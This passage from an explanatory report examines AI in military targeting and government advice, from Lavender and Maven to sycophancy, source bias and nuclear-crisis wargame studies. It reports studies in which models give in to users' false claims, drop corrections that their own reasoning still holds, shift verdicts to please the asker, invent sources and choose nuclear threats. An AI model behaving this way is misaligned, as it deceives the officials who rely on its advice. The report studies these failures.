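A machine-written draft could still be useful. Lawyers already use templates, and a draft that sets out every legal question in order may stop a tired lawyer from forgetting one. It would help to know how often lawyers rewrite the drafts and how often somebody refuses the strike. If both almost never happen, the drafts are probably replacing the lawyers' judgement.

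Gary Corn, once a senior lawyer on the staff of America's top military officer, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A fluent justification is not enough to show that it was. Investigators would also need to know what the lawyer and the commander had seen for themselves, and what they knew about the software's errors.

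### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations of hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. Press reports citing Israeli intelligence sources described two systems, Gospel in late 2023 and Lavender in 2024. According to Airwars' summary of the claims, Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", and Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

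At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. But the same source spoke of handling "dozens" a day, and sixty reviews of that length take only 20 minutes, so the number of names can't fully explain the haste. The source may have had many other duties, or the unit may have decided that a longer review wasn't worth the time. The second possibility is worse, because the army would have chosen a brief review when it could have had a longer one.

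Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, writes that Israeli forces largely ignored Lavender's "10% false positive rate". The figure probably means that about one in ten people on the list was wrongly listed, or about 3,700 of the 37,000. Strictly defined, a false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags. If Lavender had screened half a million people with no link to Hamas, a 10% rate by that definition would have put 50,000 of them on the list, more than the list's total. The estimate of 3,700 depends on how the army checked a sample and whether it counted, say, a police officer or a civil servant employed by Hamas as a correct match.

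The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify people as militants, and said that Lavender was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. The dispute is partly about words, since a database can hold scores produced by a machine-learning model, and partly about how analysts used the list. Lavender in effect made the identifications if analysts approved names after 20 seconds, but it only gave them a place to start if they examined each person afresh.

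Official disclosures have not settled the question. According to Airwars, as of March 2026 no country using AI to pick targets had officially acknowledged killing civilians in such strikes, except possibly the United States in one case. The public therefore has anonymous officers' recollections and a general denial, but no Israeli case file showing what an analyst saw before approving a name.

### The case for using the software

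Officers who favour these systems argue that sensors collect far more data than people can review, and that overlooked information can also lead to deaths. A recent photograph of children playing beside a suspected depot protects them only if somebody sees it before the strike. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said that the military's limited ability to gather and analyse data had slowed operations in Afghanistan, Lyngaas reported. Kurilla said AI turns hundreds of thousands of data points into something more coherent, which gives commanders "decision advantage". NDTV quotes Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

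Speed matters when a missile launcher may move within minutes. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the Afghan war a four-star general had to approve every bomb. He said restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people had died as a result. His complaint is about the rules, which the military could relax without AI. But the magazine adds that AI could make vetting targets faster and more accurate, giving commanders more confidence that they would limit civilian harm. If so, a commander could keep a demanding review without losing the target.

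People also make mistakes that software might prevent. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on thousands of past incidents to examine how AI could protect civilians. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location, attacked it, and caused casualties among civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the pilot's aim point with the original report might have caught the mismatch. Software also applies the same rule to every image, while a tired analyst may not. But if the rule is bad, software repeats the same mistake every time, whereas different analysts would make different mistakes.

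Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, had seen poor intelligence in Afghanistan lead to misidentified targets and needless deaths of soldiers and civilians. According to a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in the Australian magazine Inside Story, he and his colleagues mainly wanted to save soldiers and don't seem to have given much attention to civilian casualties. Their focus on soldiers suggests that nobody should assume the software automatically protects civilians, though it doesn't make the software worse at protecting them.

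The military can use the time a faster system saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Kurilla described his system's achievement as the ability to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping legally required precautions.

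### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and the American news site The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia, one of the few attempts to use figures to test whether AI reduces civilian harm in practice. Manson had reported that Maven arrived at a base there in December 2017, so Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars had tracked alleged US strikes in the country throughout both periods. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts below, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

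| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths matches the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that calculation, 35 of the 54 additional deaths match the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect a higher death rate per strike. The higher rate is weak evidence of a change, because one or two very deadly strikes could account for it. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

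The comparison can't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required US forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without new software. Shabibi named all of them, and wrote that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm was "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

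He found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a narrower finding than some readers may take from the headline. The data support that finding, although they can't rule out a benefit masked by the looser rules. Palantir has made civilian protection part of its pitch to Washington, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) noted on the day the study appeared. A company spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures don't support that claim.

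Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without making any single strike less accurate. The programme aimed to find more targets and speed up targeting. If it succeeded, US forces could carry out more strikes, and total civilian deaths could rise even if deaths per strike stayed the same or fell. The claims that AI makes strikes more precise and that it gets more civilians killed could therefore both be true.

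A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same period, but the military may be unable to provide the records. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was among those Moore had described.

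## How much is an AI output worth as evidence for a decision?

Suppose the US military found its records of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and they showed that software had flagged the target. An investigator would still have to work out how strong the flag was as evidence. If the software flags almost every building, a flag gives little reason to suspect any one of them.

An AI output supports a claim only if the output is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting the output if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the output is no evidence either way, and a higher ratio means stronger support. The updated odds that the claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

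### An invented example

The minister who wants to close the Rivers Inspectorate asks a chatbot whether the closure is justified. A closure counts as justified if the environment agency already does all the checks that the smaller body does. In this hypothetical example, somebody has tested her prompt on hundreds of past closures where auditors later established the facts. All the numbers are invented.

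With a neutral prompt, the chatbot answered "justified" in 80% of the cases where that was true and 30% of those where it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. If the minister starts from even odds, one "justified" answer raises them to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. That is evidence, but few people would consider it enough to justify closing a dam inspectorate.

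Now suppose she tells the chatbot that she needs to defend the closure and asks it to confirm that the closure is justified. With this leading prompt, it answers "justified" in 95% of cases where the closure is justified and 85% of cases where it isn't. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so the answer raises the probability only to about 53%, even though it may sound more confident than before.

She could also keep the neutral prompt, ask it five times and cite one favourable answer. If the answers are independent, the probability that a false claim gets at least one favourable answer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

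| What the minister does | Favourable answer if true | Favourable answer if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a neutral prompt once | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Asks a leading prompt once | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Asks a neutral prompt five times, cites one favourable answer | over 99% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |

In all three cases, parliament hears the same sentence. If the other four answers were unfavourable and she had reported them too, the probability would have dropped to about 2%.

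The answers are probably not independent, because a chatbot that has learned a mistaken idea about dam inspections is likely to repeat it. The true figure for a false claim would therefore lie somewhere between 30% and 83%. Five favourable answers out of five are also much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experts. The starting odds matter too. If only one closure in ten is justified, one favourable answer to a neutral question raises the probability from 10% to about 23%.

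### Agreement with the person who asks

Nobody can work out these rates for a real minister's prompt without seeing it, but experiments have measured several things that bring the two rates closer together. One is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used one language model to play a stubborn, mistaken user and tested how long other models would stick to the truth. Each of the 100 starting questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" only if it stated the falsehood as a general fact in its own voice. Within five turns, the four commercial models collapsed on between 25% of the questions (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Within 25 turns, the range was 65%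 to 97%. These figures include the two to eight questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested and also judged the responses, although a person who labelled 100 of the turns agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

If a model asserts 97% of falsehoods after enough pressure, the likelihood ratio is only 1.03 even if it also asserts every truth. Few officials would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, but Germany's digital minister described four or five rounds, which is about where the lower figures apply. Nothing suggests that he was pressing a false claim. An official who objects to an unwelcome answer for that many rounds should trust the last answer less than the first.

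The problem may also not be visible in the reply. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, they found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreement a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply.

On contested questions, an assistant's answer depends heavily on how the user raises the subject. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to vaccine safety. Simulated users either asked for the assistant's opinion or argued for one side without asking. The assistants ended up mirroring the user, whichever side the user took, in a median of 50% of topics when the user asked for an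 opinion and 79% when the user argued. A civil servant who pastes in the department's case for a policy and asks for improvements is much closer to the users who argued.

Asking a chatbot whether the wording of a prompt influenced its answer doesn't help much. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examined cases where a suggestion in the prompt had demonstrably changed the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed its answer to the suggestion in 10% of those cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also attributed its answer to the suggestion in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

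Some evidence points the other way. The same study found that leading models were rarely swayed on plain trivia questions and gave in mostly on questions built around common misconceptions. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to about a fifth of the stereotypes that users pressed on them over 25 turns, far less often than they gave in to factual errors. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, varied how a prompt presented an existing view and who supposedly held it, and found much smaller effects in five newer models than in older ones. Anthropic's own audit, as reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 1.77 for Opus 5. But the audit looked for unprompted excesses of praise, agreement or apology. A model could avoid these and still tell a minister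 that her false claim was true, and the average score can't be turned into a likelihood ratio.

Users can also change how they present a question. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models' replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal than the same models' independent evaluations. An official might therefore get a more useful answer by submitting a proposal without saying who wrote it or what the department hopes to hear.

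### What AlgorithmWatch's adviser tests add

In AlgorithmWatch's test, a model drafted replies to two emails about AI regulation. It reversed its verdict on the evidence when a CDU politician replaced an SPD one, but gave its confidence as "Medium confidence" in both replies.

The two emails differed in more than the politician's name. The office of the SPD's Saskia Esken wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Friedrich Merz's office worried about compliance costs, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The comparison therefore can't show that the name caused the reversal. It may be the sycophancy that Tang's and Nogueira's teams measured, in a more official setting. Whatever the cause, if the model's verdict on the evidence follows the letter-writer's opinion, it is worth nothing as evidence about regulation.

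Another test changed only the named source of an argument. A model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that such a stance was "highly implausible" from the foundation. Many people would instead take an argument for nuclear power more seriously if it came from a known opponent.

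In that early audit, the model usually saw the different attributions one after another in a single conversation, so it might have been comparing them. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes both the audit, which Loi ran, and a preregistered follow-up that avoided this problem by requesting each rating separately. The follow-up collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security and AI an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. An argument about civil rights scored 0.742 and 0.721 under the same names. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered its scores on both arguments by a similar amount, so the model must have responded to the combination of source and argument. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only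 small effects of this kind.

Loi thinks models can take sources into account. If a claim can't be checked directly, it is reasonable to ask who is making it and what they stand to lose. But he objects to folding that judgement into a score for the argument's strength without saying so. An official who reads "0.36" would probably conclude that the reasoning is weak, when the score might be low only because the model rated CODEPINK as an unlikely author.

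### Political slant

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly scored left of centre. Grok had moved right on one quiz since earlier testing, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the conservative social network Gab built as an alternative, gave conservative answers to almost everything but varied its answers on 42.5% of the questions. Brookings acknowledges that quizzes are a crude measure, and hardly any official would ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a slogan.

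Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that some of the models' political slant is sycophancy. They gathered 30,990 responses from six models, changing only what the prompt said about the person asking. On 500 survey questions that sharply divide Americans, the models' default answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%, a smaller change, partly because the default share was already high. The models usually described the default asker as a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and when asked what that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

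A model's answers can still be useful evidence if its slant is known. Suppose a left-leaning model endorses a left-wing policy in 90% of cases where the policy works and 60% of cases where it fails. Its endorsement is weak evidence that the policy will work, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But it rejects 40% of the failures and only 10% of the successes, so a rejection favours failure by 4 to 1. The answer that goes against the slant is more informative. This works only if the slant stays constant, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a minister can shift it by mentioning her party.

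### Invented and irrelevant sources

A reference adds little to an AI output's value as evidence until somebody checks it, because the reference may be fictitious, like the football match that Copilot gave West Midlands Police. An official can't infer much about one product from another's error rate, because the rate depends on the model, the subject and whether the software searches the web. Ordinary instructions may also affect the rate. Most ministers like concise briefings, and AlgorithmWatch mentions research suggesting that asking an AI to "be more concise" can produce more inaccuracies.

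If someone checks a source the chatbot cited and finds that it exists and supports the claim, the official can cite that source instead of the chatbot. If the source doesn't exist, that is a reason to doubt the rest of the answer, including the parts nobody can check.

A source can be real but irrelevant, and a civil servant who checks only that the links open would not notice. Brookings asked Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, about public funding for broadcasters. The answer linked to one article on public broadcasting and several on other subjects, such as education, the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

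### Simulated international crises

Advice in a crisis is harder to check because it often involves predicting what an adversary will do next. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known early study, which Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. Five models acted for rival states over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 preset actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All of them were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, occasionally nuclear. Those models are now several generations old. More recently, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had leading models command opposing sides in a simulated nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models'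 behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but that the norm against using nuclear weapons didn't restrain them. Under pressure they reduced their violence but never made a concession.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, then tried to separate a model's tendencies from chance variation in a single run. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to national survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the answer options each time. In the escalation scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation, through threatening and using conventional force, to threatening and using nuclear weapons.

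The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A national security adviser who used the minister's trick of asking five times and citing one answer would therefore often have a choice of policies. A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight in escalation and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

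The country a model played affected its choices more than the added sentences about survival and a possible strategic strike. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when the prompt made North Korea the decision-maker and about 10% for the United States. The added sentences raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. The gap between countries might be prejudice absorbed from the training text or a fair reflection of different national doctrines, and the test doesn't show which. In an earlier foreign-policy benchmark, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* also describes, models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The two tests used different models and options, so both results may be right, but an official could hardly correct for a bias that changes direction between tests.

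These results don't measure whether the advice was good. The scenarios have no correct answers and the team collected no human ones, so neither probability in the likelihood ratio is known. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. The multiple-choice format also left out the files, colleagues and option of asking for more information that a real adviser would have. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

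The studies show that a model can give different answers to the same crisis question, so whoever presents a single answer should know how much the answers vary. They also suggest testing the exact system in use, because a model with its own instructions and documents may behave quite differently from the same model without them.

### Where AI forecasts match the experts

The best case for AI advice comes from forecasting, where predictions can be checked against what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

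In 2024, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, were still clearly better than language models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists early results from the forecasting test ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language models between 0.122 and 0.136. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had concluded that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best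 human forecasters*.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform behind the cup, also pits AI systems against a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of system still matters a lot. A team of all 274 AI entrants lost by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual AI system.

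Some older findings now look out of date. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly scored worse than if they had simply quoted the base rate, which is how often such events happen. The study should still worry an official using an ordinary chatbot, because the most successful AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems that combine several models and gather their own data. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose chatbots only about six months behind them.

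However, ministers mostly need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if they made a particular decision. A tournament question might be whether a dam will fail this year, while a minister needs to know how closing the inspectorate would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

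Even a perfect conditional forecast might not answer her question. Governments may tend to close inspectorates where the dams are already sound. A forecaster could then correctly predict that dams will rarely fail after a closure, even though closing an inspectorate that oversees crumbling dams would be dangerous.

### Validation that would justify reliance

An official can still rely on a system that nobody understands if someone has tested it properly on the kind of question she is asking. The tournaments are examples of such tests. Metaculus (2026) uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows, gives the models a standard prompt, scores both accuracy and *calibration* (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), and compares the results with those of people. The questions need to be open because a model may have read about past events during training. According to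 *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, telling a model to forget what it learned after a certain date does not reproduce real ignorance.

For the Rivers Inspectorate, the ministry would have to choose the model version and the prompt in advance, then run them on many comparable cases, including plenty where the right answer is no. It would need both rates from the invented example, since a chatbot that always answers "justified" gets every true case right. Small trials prove less than people expect, because a system that endorses none of 20 false cases could still wrongly endorse about 14% of false cases overall. The ministry should also reword the prompt, reverse it and repeat it, and compare the results with those of its own analysts. It would need to repeat the test for each new model version.

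A ministry could do this for claims that two bodies' duties overlap, and an army could do it for software that spots trucks in satellite images, because someone can eventually find out whether the output was correct. But no later event will show whether the savings are worth a slightly higher risk of a dam failing. A chatbot can set out arguments on that question, and the minister may find one persuasive, but she would have to defend it as her own.

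## Do officials and soldiers defer to machine advice?

Most AI outputs in government do harm only if somebody acts on them, or fails to act because of them. Even a ministry that has tested its software thoroughly therefore needs to know what its staff do when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly as "automation bias", but not all of their results show people deferring to machines.

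Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice, as the minister does when she cites an audit that never took place. In an *omission error*, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning, as an analyst might overlook a family in a building that the software hadn't flagged. The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject machine advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

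Both failings have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. Human factors also played a part, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

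### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much to establish the idea of automation bias through their work for NASA on automated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and press a button whenever the plane passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone.

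Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right. A student could therefore catch any mistake by looking at another part of the same screen.

The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure in the third row is calculated from Skitka's other averages because she didn't report it.

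| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

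Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the new mistakes. The aid was wrong on 12% of events. If the students had behaved the same way at any error rate, it would have stopped improving their overall results at about 20%. That calculation treats all events as equally important, but in targeting, finding eleven extra trucks would not make up for sending soldiers to four wrong houses.

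The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. The closest link was with agreeing that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". Students who agreed with this tended to follow more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour to themselves.

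Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs that they had expected but that were not there. If officials' memories work in the same way, a commander could sincerely but wrongly tell an inquiry that an image had confirmed a software warning.

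### Workload, reliability and shared responsibility

*Automation bias* comes partly from limited attention. According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a decision support system. Accepting the answer on the screen is quicker than checking it.

A good track record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, but that doesn't make worse software safer. Suppose one tool errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch half the errors, while a better tool errs in two and its users catch neither. The better tool still leaves fewer mistakes, two instead of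 five, but its users get almost no practice at spotting them.

In Skitka's next experiment, 48 pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka had considered that a second person might not help because of *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. A strike that passes through five offices may get fewer real checks than it appears to if each office assumes that the others have looked.

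Some apparent deference to machines is obedience to rules. Robodebt's compliance officers allegedly could not check the automated result against evidence on file, so their trust in it hardly mattered. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if military procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote them are at fault. They also doubt early reports that Israeli analysts had only seconds to review names from Lavender. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. On that account, an analyst could follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong names, and training the analyst would do little to prevent it.

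### Following the advice one already agrees with

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, suspected that officials might follow machine advice more selectively than the cockpit research suggested. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. To test whether people defer more to machines than to human experts, they told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often.

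A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the tool itself is fair. The experiment found no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from a person.

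Suppose a tool flags ten teachers in each of two equally large groups, and half the flags in each group are wrong. A head teacher distrusts the first group and acts on nine of its flags, but acts on only four in the second. If she can't tell the right flags from the wrong ones, she will wrongly penalise, on average, 4.5 teachers in the first group and two in the second. An audit of the tool alone would find that it treated both groups alike.

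In a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They ran it soon after a national scandal in which an algorithm had helped the authorities accuse families of childcare-benefit fraud, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but it may also be that the earlier finding of selective adherence does not hold for officials. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have since argued that research on algorithms in government should take seriously both cognitive biases and the organisational problems they can cause.

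Dutch police officers did show something close to selective adherence, though no stereotype was involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers up to three imaginary crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to block, which either matched or contradicted the officers' professional intuition. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with what they already thought.

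Selten and colleagues concluded from this that experienced officers may overrule faulty AI advice, which is reassuring, but that fair AI advice probably won't correct the officers' own prejudices. Their results can't show how often either would happen, because an officer who rejects advice on a hunch may be right or wrong. For example, an officer who has worked the same streets for twenty years might know about an alley that is missing from the system's data.

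When an official cites an AI output for a decision she already wanted, selective adherence (following advice only when it suits her) matters more than automation bias (trusting the machine too much). If a minister closes the Rivers Inspectorate because she trusts a chatbot too much, a better answer might have saved it. A better answer would not have helped if she was going to ignore any advice to keep the inspectorate, and Parliament would have heard about the chatbot only when it agreed with her. She may be honest about this, because people who find an answer convincing seldom ask whether they would have found the opposite answer equally convincing.

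### Soldiers, the public and what they know about AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out whether people who understand AI rely on it more sensibly. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer.

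People with the least background in AI (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

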